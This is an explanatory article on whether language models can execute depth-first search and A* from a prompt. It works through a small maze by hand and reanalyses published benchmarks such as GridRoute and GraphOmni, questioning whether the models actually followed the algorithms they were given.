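# Whether language models can carry out search algorithms such as depth-first search and A* in text, and how to test it

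## Depth-first search, A* and what counts as running them

Search algorithms look for a route through a set of possibilities by following a fixed rule about what to examine next. The possibilities might be the squares of a maze, the towns on a road map or the positions of a puzzle. They form a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Depth-first search and A* (pronounced "A star") are two standard search algorithms. Each fits on a page of code, and a computer that executes that code has clearly run the algorithm.

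Whether a language model has run a search algorithm is open to dispute. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of symbols. In use, the model extends a given text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt can hold a map of a maze and an instruction to run depth-first search on it. Before answering, the model may write intermediate text, usually called a chain of thought, though Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) consider that name a little fanciful in *Beyond Semantics*. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long intermediate text before they answer. A prompt can also forbid written steps and ask for the path alone, a format called path-only output here.

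In-context execution means carrying out a procedure stated in the prompt by generating text, with no code run and no retraining. The written record of the steps, in order, is the trace. The question is whether models really do execute search algorithms in this sense, or whether they produce output that merely looks right. Before anyone can test that, they have to settle what a correct run consists of, and this turns out to be less obvious than the textbooks suggest. A maze small enough to check by hand brings out most of the trouble:

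```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
row 0      .       .       .       .
row 1      S       .       #       G
row 2      .       .       #       .
row 3      .       .       .       .
```

Cells are written as (row, column), counting from (0,0) at the top left. The start S is (1,0), the goal G is (1,3), and there are walls at (1,2) and (2,2). A move goes one cell up, down, left or right. The shortest path goes above the walls and takes 5 moves, while any path below them takes at least 7.

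### Depth-first search

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it will go, then returns to the most recent place with an untried option. Charles Pierre Trémaux, a French telegraph engineer, studied a version of it in the nineteenth century as a way to solve mazes.

The algorithm keeps two records. The frontier holds cells it has discovered but not yet processed, and the visited set holds cells it has already processed. In depth-first search the frontier is a stack, so the last cell added ("pushed") is the first removed ("popped"). Each round pops the top cell. If that cell is already in the visited set, the algorithm discards it and pops the next. Otherwise it marks the cell as visited, examines its neighbours and pushes those that are free and unvisited. Popping a cell and examining its neighbours in this way is called an expansion. Each stack entry also records its parent, the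 cell whose expansion added it, so that the algorithm can trace the path back from the goal.

Depth-first search needs no separate instruction to backtrack. At a dead end it has nothing to push, so the next pop returns a cell it pushed earlier.

One more thing needs fixing, the order in which a cell's neighbours go onto the stack. Let it be right, left, down, up. Since the last one pushed comes off first, the search tries up before anything else. The whole run looks like this, with the top of the stack on the right:

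| Step | Popped | Pushed | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | (1,1), (2,0), (0,0) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,0) |
| 2 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,1) |
| 3 | (0,1) | (0,2), (1,1) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (1,1) |
| 4 | (1,1) | (2,1) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,1) |
| 5 | (2,1) | (2,0), (3,1) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (3,1) |
| 6 | (3,1) | (3,2), (3,0) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (3,2) (3,0) |
| 7 | (3,0) | (2,0) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (3,2) (2,0) |
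| 8 | (2,0) | nothing: dead end | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (3,2) |
| 9 | (3,2) | (3,3) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (3,3) |
| 10 | (3,3) | (2,3) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (2,3) |
| 11 | (2,3) | (1,3) | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) (1,3) |
| 12 | (1,3), the goal | | (1,1) (2,0) (0,2) (2,0) |

Following the parents back from the goal gives the path (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3), (2,3), (1,3), which is 9 moves. This is the correct output even though it is nearly twice the minimum length, because depth-first search does not guarantee a shortest path. At (0,1), two moves into a shortest path, the search goes down instead of right because the cell below comes off the stack first. The cell to the right, (0,2), is on the stack from step 3 until the search ends and is never popped.

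The cells popped at steps 8 and 9, (2,0) and (3,2), are not neighbours, so the list of popped cells is not a path and copying it out as the answer would be wrong.

Marking each cell as visited when it goes on the stack would remove the duplicates, but the search would no longer be depth-first. Tarjan (2023), whose 1972 paper is the usual reference for depth-first search, shows this in *COS 226 Precept 8 Class Notes Fall 2023*. He replaces the queue in ordinary breadth-first code with a stack and uses graphs of four and five vertices to show that the result, which he calls "quick search", does not visit vertices in depth-first order. The fix is to mark a vertex only when it comes off the stack and to allow several copies of it on the stack.

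This is a common error. David Eppstein found it in his students' final exams, and his post *stack based graph traversal* (2013), on his blog 11011110, lists three textbooks that make it, along with the Wikipedia article as it stood until the day he posted. He explains that neighbours are attached too early to cells near the start, when a proper depth-first search would have reached them further down.

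On the 4×4 grid, the mistake changes the answer. If the search marks (1,1) from (1,0) at step 1, it can no longer push (1,1) from (0,1) at step 3. It instead continues right through (0,2) and (0,3) and reaches the goal in 5 moves. So the faulty version finds a shortest path, unlike the correct one. Language models learn from text that includes wrong descriptions of this kind, and a model that answers "5 moves" might have followed the faulty procedure correctly. The instruction "use depth-first search with a stack" alone does not specify which version to use.

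### A*

Two older algorithms lead up to A*. Breadth-first search replaces the stack with a queue, so it takes the oldest cell on the frontier first and covers everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on. Dijkstra's algorithm handles links of unequal length by always taking the frontier node with the shortest known path from the start. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) dates both to 1959 and credits breadth-first search to Edward Moore. Neither algorithm uses the goal's location to choose where to search next. On the example grid, breadth-first search takes 13 of the 14 free cells off its queue before it finds a 5-move path.

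A* adds an estimate of how far there is still to go. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave each node n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to n found so far, and h(n) is an estimate, the heuristic, of the cost from n to the goal. On a grid the usual choice for h is the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. For the start (1,0) and the goal (1,3) that is 0 + 3 = 3.

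The frontier is now a priority queue ordered by f, often called the open list in writing about A*, and the visited set becomes the closed list. At each step, the algorithm removes the cell with the lowest f from the open list. If that cell is the goal, the algorithm stops and follows the parents back to the start. Otherwise, it moves the cell to the closed list and computes g and f for each free neighbour. It adds new neighbours to the open list. If a neighbour is already there, the algorithm updates its g and parent only if the new route has a lower g.

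Why should this give a shortest path? The estimate has to meet a condition. It is consistent if, for every cell n and neighbour n′,

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′)

where c(n, n′) is the cost of the step, and h is zero at the goal. In words, a single step can't reduce the estimate by more than the step costs. The Manhattan distance passes, because one move changes either the row or the column by one and so changes h by exactly one, and one move costs one.

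Now suppose that at some point A* removes a cell by a route that isn't the cheapest, and let n be the first cell where this happens. Write g*(n) for the true cheapest cost, so that g(n) > g*(n). Walk along a cheapest path from the start to n until you meet the first cell that A* has not yet closed, and call it n′. The cell just before n′ was closed at its correct cost, because n is the first mistake, and closing it gave n′ its correct cost as well. (If n′ is n itself, that already contradicts the assumption.) Let d be the remaining distance along the path from n′ to n. Applying the consistency condition one step at a time gives h(n′) ≤ d + h(n), and so

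f(n′) = g*(n′) + h(n′) ≤ g*(n′) + d + h(n) = g*(n) + h(n) < g(n) + h(n) = f(n).

So n′ was on the open list with a lower score than n, and A* would have taken it first. A* therefore never closes a cell, including the goal, before finding the shortest path to it, so it never has to reopen one.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also prove the guarantee under a weaker condition, that h never exceeds the length of the shortest remaining path, but then the algorithm must be able to reopen closed cells. Under either condition, the guarantee depends on which moves are allowed. They point out that on a road map the sum of horizontal and vertical distance (the Manhattan distance) can overestimate the remaining distance, since roads may run diagonally. It can also overestimate on a grid that permits diagonal moves, so A* may miss the shortest path if a prompt combines such moves with the Manhattan distance.

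Running A* on the example also requires a tie-breaking rule, which decides which of the cells with equal f the algorithm expands first. The 1968 paper mostly leaves this rule to the reader. It says "Resolve ties arbitrarily", except that a goal node always wins. Ties are common on a grid because a move towards the goal adds one to g and subtracts one from h, leaving f unchanged, while a move away adds two to f. The start has f = 3, so all the other cells score 3, 5, 7 or some higher odd number, and many share a score.

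One common rule is to remove the cell with the lower h first or, if those are equal, the cell that was added to the list earlier. The run below uses this rule and inserts neighbours in the same order as before (right, left, down, up). The open list shows each cell's f and h, with the next cell to be removed on the left.

| Removal | Cell | Added | Open list afterwards (f/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | (1,1), (2,0), (0,0) | (1,1) 3/2, (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4 |
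| 2 | (1,1) | (2,1), (0,1) | (2,1) 5/3, (0,1) 5/3, (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4 |
| 3 | (2,1) | (3,1) | (0,1) 5/3, (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4, (3,1) 7/4 |
| 4 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (0,2) 5/2, (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4, (3,1) 7/4 |
| 5 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (0,3) 5/1, (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4, (3,1) 7/4 |
| 6 | (0,3) | (1,3) | (1,3) 5/0, (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4, (3,1) 7/4 |
| 7 | (1,3), the goal | | (2,0) 5/4, (0,0) 5/4, (3,1) 7/4 |

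The path is (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (1,3), 5 moves, after 7 expansions. Now drop the preference for low h, so that ties on f go straight to whichever cell arrived earlier:

| Removal | Cell | Added | Open list afterwards (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | (1,1), (2,0), (0,0) | (1,1) 3, (2,0) 5, (0,0) 5 |
| 2 | (1,1) | (2,1), (0,1) | (2,0) 5, (0,0) 5, (2,1) 5, (0,1) 5 |
| 3 | (2,0) | (3,0) | (0,0) 5, (2,1) 5, (0,1) 5, (3,0) 7 |
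| 4 | (0,0) | nothing | (2,1) 5, (0,1) 5, (3,0) 7 |
| 5 | (2,1) | (3,1) | (0,1) 5, (3,0) 7, (3,1) 7 |
| 6 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (0,2) 5, (3,0) 7, (3,1) 7 |
| 7 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (0,3) 5, (3,0) 7, (3,1) 7 |
| 8 | (0,3) | (1,3) | (1,3) 5, (3,0) 7, (3,1) 7 |
| 9 | (1,3), the goal | | (3,0) 7, (3,1) 7 |

The path is the same, but finding it took 9 expansions. A third rule, which breaks ties on f in favor of the most recently added node, takes only 6. These counts include removing the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael count a node as expanded only when the algorithm generates its successors, which it never does for the goal, so under their definition each count drops by one. The difference is small, but it can lead a grader to mark a model wrong for reporting 6 when the answer key has 7.

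Tie-breaking matters outside toy examples too. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, ran A* on 1,104 problems from planning competitions with a five-minute limit. With one of their two heuristics, A* solved 443 problems when it broke ties by earlier arrival, and 558 when it broke them by lower h, then earlier arrival. Planning problems like these have far more tied nodes than most maps do, so a gap this large is unlikely in ordinary route-finding.

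Even a full tie-breaking rule may not determine an A* run. An implementation can discard a duplicate state as soon as it is generated, or add it to the open list and discard it on removal. Both versions are A*, and both are used in working software. Suzuki and Fukunaga (2026) prove in "Eager vs. Lazy Duplicate Detection in A*" that when ties go to the earlier arrival, the two policies expand the same states in the same order, as long as a state whose cost improves counts as a new arrival. When ties go to the latest arrival, either policy can expand arbitrarily many more states than the other.

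### Four claims about a run

Suppose a model gets the 4×4 grid and depth-first instructions that specify the pushing order and the marking rule. It writes some steps and then a path, and someone reports that the model "can run depth-first search". That claim might mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can be worthless as evidence for another.

The weakest is that the path is valid: it goes from start to goal one cell at a time, stays on the grid and hits no obstacle. Checking this takes only the map and the path, which is why many experiments stop there. They report final-answer accuracy, the share of cases in which the result is correct, whatever the steps were. In *GridRoute*, for example, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) prompted models to follow depth-first search, A* or Dijkstra's algorithm, then scored the returned route on whether it connects the two points, avoids the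 obstacles and is as short as possible. This is a reasonable test of route-finding, but it can penalise a model for following depth-first search correctly. Depth-first search gives a 9-move path on the example grid, which counts as suboptimal, while a model that ignores the instruction and finds the shorter route over the top gets full marks.

For A*, a higher score is at least some evidence that the model ran it, but the score can't identify the algorithm, because breadth-first search with the same neighbour order returns exactly the same path.

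A trace is legal if the algorithm permits every step in it, whatever the tie-breaking rule. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* similarly defines a search trace as any sequence of steps that satisfies the algorithm's constraints. This is the natural standard for A*, since Hart, Nilsson and Raphael treat the versions with different tie-breaking rules as one set of algorithms. It is still a strict standard. On the example grid, a legal A* trace always removes (1,1) second, because no other open cell has f = 3, and never removes anything in the bottom row, where f is at least 7. It takes between 6 and 9 expansions and always ends in the same 5-move path. A trace that closes (3,1) while (0,1) is still open with a lower f of 5 is not A*, even if each line looks fine on its own. Checkers can miss this error. The validator that Valmeekam and colleagues built lists seven kinds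 of error, but closing a cell that did not have the lowest f isn't among them.

Legality is a much weaker requirement for depth-first search. If the algorithm may try neighbours in any order at each cell, some legal run produces every valid path that never revisits a cell, including the 5-move path over the top and an 11-move one that winds through the whole left half of the grid first. A legal trace still shows something about the model's bookkeeping, since the visited set and the backtracking have to be right, but legality doesn't restrict which of these paths the model returns.

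The stricter standard is therefore an exact trace, which matches the single run that the stated neighbour order and tie-breaking rule determine. A recursive program, for example, has no explicit stack and tries neighbours in the order listed. Given the order right, left, down, up, it goes right first, travels through (1,1), (2,1), (2,0), (3,0) and along the bottom row, meets no dead end, and also finds a path of 9 moves. That run is legal and its length matches the answer key, but it isn't the run the prompt asked for, in which the last neighbour pushed comes off the stack first.

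By this standard, a model that is told to run this particular depth-first search and returns the 5-move path has solved the maze but not run the algorithm. This is clear from the answer alone, without the trace. The grid is therefore a discriminating instance for depth-first search, meaning a problem on which the requested algorithm gives a different result from the likely shortcuts. It is not a discriminating instance for telling A* from breadth-first search.

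Exact matching is a fair test only when the rules determine every step. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases, where they do and where they don't. The researchers trained small models from scratch on A* traces, in which a `create` line records each cell added to the open list, with its g and h, and a `close` line records each cell removed. When the A* program that produced the traces broke ties by a fixed rule, each maze had one correct trace, so the models' output could be checked token by token. Most of the models passed on more than 90% of the test mazes, with traces thousands of tokens long. When the program broke ties at random, each maze could have many correct traces, so the researchers counted a maze as solved if any one of 64 attempts contained a shortest path. This is a lenient test, and it checks the answer rather than the search steps. The models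 had also learned A* from many examples, so their success does not show that a model can follow the algorithm from a description in the prompt.

The hardest claim to establish is that the answer depends on the trace. A model could write an exact trace by copying a familiar pattern and find the right path some other way. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to write breadth-first and depth-first traces for puzzles about converting resources. They checked the search and the final plan independently because a correct plan can come with an invalid search. They also found the reverse. In 213 responses, the whole search passed the check but the plan failed because it ran out of some resource. In those cases, the models weren't simply reading the plan off the search steps.

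Researchers who train models on search traces are sometimes careful about this. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), whose training data come from a modified A* working on number puzzles, explicitly does not assume that the trained model implements A* internally. The problem is harder when a model outputs only a path. There are then no steps to check for being legal or exact, so the only possible comparison is between the model's path and the one the algorithm would have returned.

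When there is a trace, reading it isn't enough to tell whether the answer depends on it; one has to change the trace and see what happens. On the example grid, one could stop the model after step 8, delete (3,2) from its written stack, and let it continue. A model that works from that stack would next pop (2,0), discard it as already visited, then pop (0,2) and go along the top to the goal in 5 moves. If the model still gives the 9-move path along the bottom, it got that path from somewhere other than the stack.

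## Putting the algorithm in the prompt on grids with obstacles

The obvious way to test whether a model can run a search algorithm is to write the algorithm into the prompt, attach a map and look at the answer. Li and colleagues did this in GridRoute with depth-first search, A* and Dijkstra's algorithm. They conclude that such prompts "significantly" improve route planning, especially on larger maps. Their appendix prints the prompts and the full results, so readers can check that conclusion and also ask whether any of the models ran the algorithm, which the study did not set out to measure.

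### Maps, prompts and scores

The maps are square grids with square obstacles that never overlap: two 3×3 blocks on a 10×10 grid, three 4×4 blocks on 20×20, and four 5×5 blocks on 30×30. For each map, Li and colleagues drew five start and goal pairs at random, with each start at least 30% of the grid's diagonal from its goal, and used breadth-first search to confirm that a route existed. The six models, none of them a reasoning model, are Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo, which the results tables call "ChatGPT-4".

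Li and colleagues use eight prompts. The plain one asks for a continuous path that avoids the obstacles. The step-by-step one, which they call chain-of-thought, adds instructions to check the two endpoints, list the valid moves and build the path one move at a time. The few-shot prompt contains two solved examples and advice to pick whichever move gets closest to the goal. Three more prompts contain the rules of depth-first search, A* or Dijkstra's algorithm in some detail. Of the last two, one adds the same two solved examples to Dijkstra's rules, and the other adds a single longer example with part of the search written out.

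The depth-first prompt specifies the same search as in the 4×4 example, with neighbours pushed in the order right, left, down, up, so each map has exactly one correct answer.

Li and colleagues count a route as compliant if it runs continuously from start to goal, feasible if it also avoids the obstacles, and optimal if it is also as short as possible. They report each as a share of all cases, along with run time and two measures of excess length, a geometric mean of the ratio to the shortest route and a mean squared difference. They sort failures into five types: a step that isn't one cell long, a path through an obstacle, a path off the map, an empty path, and a wrong start or end.

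The paper doesn't state the number of cases, but its figures imply there were 100. On the smallest maps, DeepSeek-V3 with the step-by-step prompt had 73% feasible routes, 72% optimal ones and a mean squared difference of 0.054. Two routes between the same cells always differ by an even number of moves, so a suboptimal route is at least two moves too long, which gives a squared difference of at least 4. If one route out of 73 was two moves too long, the mean is 4/73, or 0.0548, which is close to the reported value, so 73% means 73 cases out of 100. With 100 cases, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and probably a bit more because five cases share each map.

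The table gives the percentage of cases with a feasible route on the 10×10, 20×20 and 30×30 maps, in that order.

| Model | Plain | Step-by-step | Few-shot | Depth-first | A* | Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48, 25, 13 | 64, 66, 54 | 44, 37, 21 | 51, 27, 19 | 57, 36, 25 | 57, 33, 23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63, 52, 64 | 63, 67, 54 | 65, 54, 60 | 62, 64, 52 | 67, 61, 54 | 64, 51, 59 |
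| Qwen2.5 72B | 72, 61, 57 | 64, 66, 54 | 76, 62, 60 | 77, 62, 60 | 77, 62, 61 | 78, 62, 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69, 57, 54 | 70, 60, 62 | 70, 56, 56 | 61, 54, 57 | 82, 74, 70 | 67, 52, 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48, 26, 11 | 73, 68, 53 | 85, 70, 67 | 79, 67, 72 | 80, 74, 66 | 81, 69, 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76, 61, 62 | 84, 75, 69 | 62, 68, 67 | 3, 1, 1 | 65, 48, 41 | 78, 66, 50 |

### How much the rules helped

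The strongest evidence for algorithm prompts comes from Llama with A*. Of its 300 routes, 180 are feasible with the plain prompt, 192 with the step-by-step prompt, and 226 with the A* rules. The A* prompt's improvements over the other two are too large to attribute to chance.

DeepSeek-V3 improved more, but most of the gain has little to do with search. With the plain prompt, it returned a compliant route in 67%, 37% and 19% of cases. Every other prompt raised each figure to at least 76%, including the few-shot prompt, which names no algorithm. Qwen 32B's results barely changed, with 179 feasible routes out of 300 for the plain prompt, 178 for depth-first search, 182 for A* and 174 for Dijkstra. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with all three algorithms.

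Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They exempt the depth-first prompt from their main claim, and they report that step-by-step prompting produced the fewest errors and the most consistent results across models, and that Dijkstra was the only algorithm prompt that did as well. They use the word "significantly" but report no statistical test for it.

The step-by-step prompting rows for Qwen 7B and Qwen 72B are identical in all 18 entries, including run times of 1.89, 3.94 and 6.01 seconds, so one must be a copy. It is probably the 7B row, since that model never gets above 31% on the largest maps with any other prompt. Li and colleagues also write that algorithm prompts did particularly well against step-by-step prompting on Qwen 7B, which the printed numbers contradict. The copied row may explain some of the claimed consistency across model sizes.

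Leaving out both models, the unweighted average feasibility rates over four models and three map sizes are 54% for the plain prompt, 48% for depth-first search, 64% for Dijkstra, 65% for few-shot, 65% for A* and 67% for step-by-step. Apart from depth-first search, the prompts longer than the plain one all seem to do about equally well.

The plain prompt lacks more than an algorithm. It lists "obstacle coordinates" with no explanation, whereas the three algorithm prompts and the few-shot prompt define each obstacle as a rectangle given by two corners and include the inequalities for deciding whether a cell is inside it. The A*, Dijkstra and few-shot prompts also call for the shortest path, which the plain prompt doesn't. Any of these additions could improve a model's results even if it didn't follow the algorithm at all.

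GridRoute contains one comparison that mostly avoids this. The few-shot prompt and the version of the Dijkstra prompt with solved examples share the same two examples, the same description of obstacles and the same request for a shortest path, but the first gives the model a simple greedy rule and the second gives it Dijkstra's algorithm. Over all six models and three map sizes, spelling out the full algorithm made little difference. The greedy version produced 1,080 feasible routes out of 1,800, of which 1,015 were optimal, and the Dijkstra version produced 1,078, of which 1,017 were optimal. Li and colleagues write that the Dijkstra version outperforms the other, and it does lead when GPT-4 Turbo is excluded, but only by 61% to 59% on feasibility.

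One entry in the few-shot results can't be right either. On 30×30 maps, Qwen 72B has 60 feasible routes and 59 optimal ones, so a single route accounts for all the excess length. The mean squared difference implies that this route was 80 moves too long, but the geometric mean implies that it was only about 15% too long. Both could be true only if the shortest path had more than 500 moves, which can't happen on a 30×30 grid with four small obstacles. The feasibility counts may still be correct.

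### What a depth-first route should look like

All eight prompts tell the model to output only the path, even the step-by-step prompt, which first describes a procedure. The models seem to have mostly followed this instruction. Llama took 1.2, 1.9 and 2.8 seconds on the three map sizes with the plain prompt and 1.2, 1.9 and 2.3 seconds with the step-by-step prompt, so it can't have written out much reasoning. There is therefore no trace to inspect for any of the algorithms.

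Failures still carry some information. Every map has a route, and a correct run of depth-first search, A* or Dijkstra's algorithm always finds one, so all three prompts should produce 100% feasible routes. The highest rate in the table for any of them is 82%. In the remaining cases, the model did not execute the algorithm correctly, whatever else it may have done. (Some of these could be failures to read the map or to print the answer, but they are failures all the same.)

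Successes with A* and Dijkstra are harder to interpret, since any method that finds a shortest route would pass. Depth-first search, by contrast, should produce very poor routes if the model follows the stated order.

Suppose an empty 20×20 grid has its start at (10,14) and its goal nine moves to the left, at (10,5). The last neighbour pushed is the one above, so depth-first search climbs to the top edge. It can't go up or back down, so it steps left. Down now comes off the stack before left, so it runs to the bottom. It then steps left, climbs to the top, and continues column by column until it reaches the goal after 181 moves. A model that misread the order and tried right first would need 31 moves, still more than the necessary nine.

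On an empty grid, this search returns a shortest path only when the goal is straight above the start, or in a few cases with the start or goal on the edge. Obstacles interrupt the sweeps but do not direct the search toward the goal. If the models had been running this search, their paths should usually have included long detours and rarely been optimal.

The results look nothing like that. The table gives the feasible and optimal routes under the depth-first prompt, in percent.

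| Model | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 feasible, 47 optimal | 27, 26 | 19, 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62, 49 | 64, 50 | 52, 43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77, 69 | 62, 58 | 60, 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61, 52 | 54, 54 | 57, 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79, 65 | 67, 62 | 72, 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

On the 20×20 maps, every feasible route that Llama returned was a shortest path. Excluding GPT-4 Turbo, the instruction to run depth-first search barely changed the share of feasible routes that were optimal, which was 87% under the depth-first prompt and 90% under the plain prompt. This suggests that these models planned a direct route and ignored the algorithm in nearly all the cases they solved. However, Li and colleagues did not compare any route with the one that depth-first search would have returned, and this comparison cannot be made from averages.

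DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception. With the A* prompt, all its feasible routes were optimal on every map size, but with the depth-first prompt, 32 of 218 were not. The 13 non-optimal routes on the 30×30 maps were about twice the shortest length, typically 27 moves too long. So the depth-first prompt did affect this model's routes. But a single sweep along one column would add roughly 27 moves, and a real depth-first search would usually need many sweeps. Qwen 32B also produced detours of this kind with the few-shot prompt, which doesn't mention depth-first search.

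The printed prompt templates also never state the size of the grid, although Li and colleagues write that the task description includes it. A model can usually find a direct route without knowing the size, but it needs the size to carry out this depth-first search, which keeps turning round at the edges. If the models received the prompts as printed, none of them could have worked out the correct answer.

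With the algorithm in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo returned a compliant route in 3% of cases on the small maps and 1% on the others, compared with 98% or more with the plain prompt. Li and colleagues offer no explanation, and their chart of error types labels only the Qwen and Llama models. GPT-4 Turbo may have written code or an explanation instead of a path. It may have listed cells in the order they came off the stack, which isn't a path. Or it may have tried to write the long route that the algorithm requires and lost its place, in which case the model with the worst score was the only one that tried to follow the algorithm. Its answers took 5.0 and 11.9 seconds on the two smaller map sizes, compared with 2.3 and 3.7 for the plain prompt, which fits longer output but could also reflect a busy server.

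The two length measures can be misleading because they cover only feasible routes. In the same rows, GPT-4 Turbo gets a perfect score on both because the few feasible routes it produced were all optimal.

### Larger maps, but emptier ones

Li and colleagues call map size the dominant factor in performance, but their experiment can't separate the effect of longer routes from that of more open maps, because larger maps have both. Two 3×3 blocks cover 18% of a 10×10 grid, three 4×4 blocks cover 12% of a 20×20 grid, and four 5×5 blocks cover 11% of a 30×30 grid. The width of each block also falls from 30% to about 17% of the map's width. A longer route gives a model more chances to make a mistake, while a more open map makes each stretch of the route easier.

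This might explain why the decline is less consistent than they describe. Most models get worse from 10×10 to 20×20, but from 20×20 to 30×30 feasibility rises in 12 of the 48 combinations of model and prompt, and under the Dijkstra prompt it rises for four of the six models.

Separate square blocks also make easy mazes. They rarely create dead ends, so a solver seldom has to backtrack, and a program that ignored the obstacles and drew a single right-angled route would often succeed by luck. Li and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind, but they find that as models get larger, a growing share of their errors are paths that run through obstacles, which is also how such a program would fail.

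Models have done worse on denser mazes. *GraphWalk* (2026) gave seven OpenAI models complete 10×10 mazes as text, ten mazes each, with no tools. The models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, failed to find valid paths, and their answers often jumped between non-adjacent cells or went through walls. By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B found a feasible route on 69% of GridRoute's 10×10 maps with the plain prompt. The task format also differs, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the walls, but grid size alone is clearly a poor guide to difficulty.

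A better design varies one thing at a time. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced the MazeBench test set. In one group of its mazes, wall density stays at 25% while size ranges from 5×5 to 13×13, and in another, size stays at 9×9 while density ranges from 0 to 45%.

### Stating the rules or showing a run

GridRoute's main prompts describe an algorithm by its rules. The alternative is to show the model one or more worked runs and let it continue the pattern on a new problem. The two approaches test different abilities. Rules can determine every step, but the model has to turn them into a run. A worked run shows how to lay out the record and what backtracking looks like, but many algorithms could produce the same run, and a model can copy its appearance without having worked out the rule.

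Li and colleagues call their approach "Algorithm of Thought", but it is a different method from the earlier *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), and results for one are not evidence about the other. The 2023 method uses prompts with worked examples patterned after depth-first and breadth-first search, with failed branches and recoveries left in, so that the model can explore a problem in one or two calls. *Algorithm of Thoughts* also warns that a model may simply echo earlier examples when the new question closely resembles them.

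Even earlier, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) tried teaching depth-first search by example to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Their problems were short logic puzzles with invented words, such as whether Alex is hot, given that every impus is a dumpus, that no dumpus is hot, and so on. They could parse and check each sentence of the model's proof. Over 93% of the steps in the five-step puzzles were valid. But when several valid steps were available, the model often chose one that led away from the goal. It sometimes returned to the right path, but the longer it had been off it, the less likely it was to return.

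Depth-first search seems like it should fix this kind of failure, so Saparov and He replaced the direct proofs in the prompt with proofs written as a depth-first search, including wrong turns and recoveries. They hoped the model would learn to recover too. On 100 five-step puzzles, it got 55% of proofs right, compared with 54.5% when the prompt used direct proofs.

With 100 puzzles, an effect of several points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The text was also graded on whether it contained a valid proof of the conclusion, not on whether the model's steps followed depth-first order, so the model might have picked up some of the search pattern without any benefit. Still, there was no sign of the hoped-for improvement. InstructGPT is several generations out of date, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

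Stating the rules did no better in the early work. In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of that era, with a description of an algorithm placed before solved examples. For shortest paths on weighted graphs, the average score went from 51.51 to 51.66 with the description. The algorithm was depth-first search, which doesn't find shortest paths, so following it faithfully would not be expected to raise the score. A one-sentence instruction to construct the graph first did better, at 55.76. On cycle detection, which depth-first search does suit, the description raised the average from 66.75 to 71.78.

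*GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent comparison. One of its tasks is to give the order in which breadth-first search visits the nodes of a graph. This tests execution much better than asking for a route does, because the answer is a record of the run and the grader accepts any order the algorithm permits. *GraphOmni* tested twelve models on this task with and without the rules, and with and without five solved examples. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

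| Prompt | 5–10 nodes | 10–20 nodes | 20–30 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 51.5 | 33.9 | 14.6 |
| Rules only | 52.2 | 33.6 | 13.6 |
| Examples only | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.7 |
| Rules and examples | 63.4 | 43.5 | 19.4 |

Including the algorithm's rules in the prompt improved accuracy only when the prompt also contained examples, although Xu and colleagues conclude that algorithm prompts consistently improve accuracy on this task. The rules alone made no difference at any graph size, presumably because the models already knew breadth-first search. Examples alone helped only on the smallest graphs. Rules and examples together worked better than either alone, perhaps because the examples show how to apply the rules to a graph written in that format. Stronger models show the same pattern. For the five closed models, accuracy on the largest graphs averaged roughly 24% with the question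 only, 22% with rules, 19% with examples and 32% with both.

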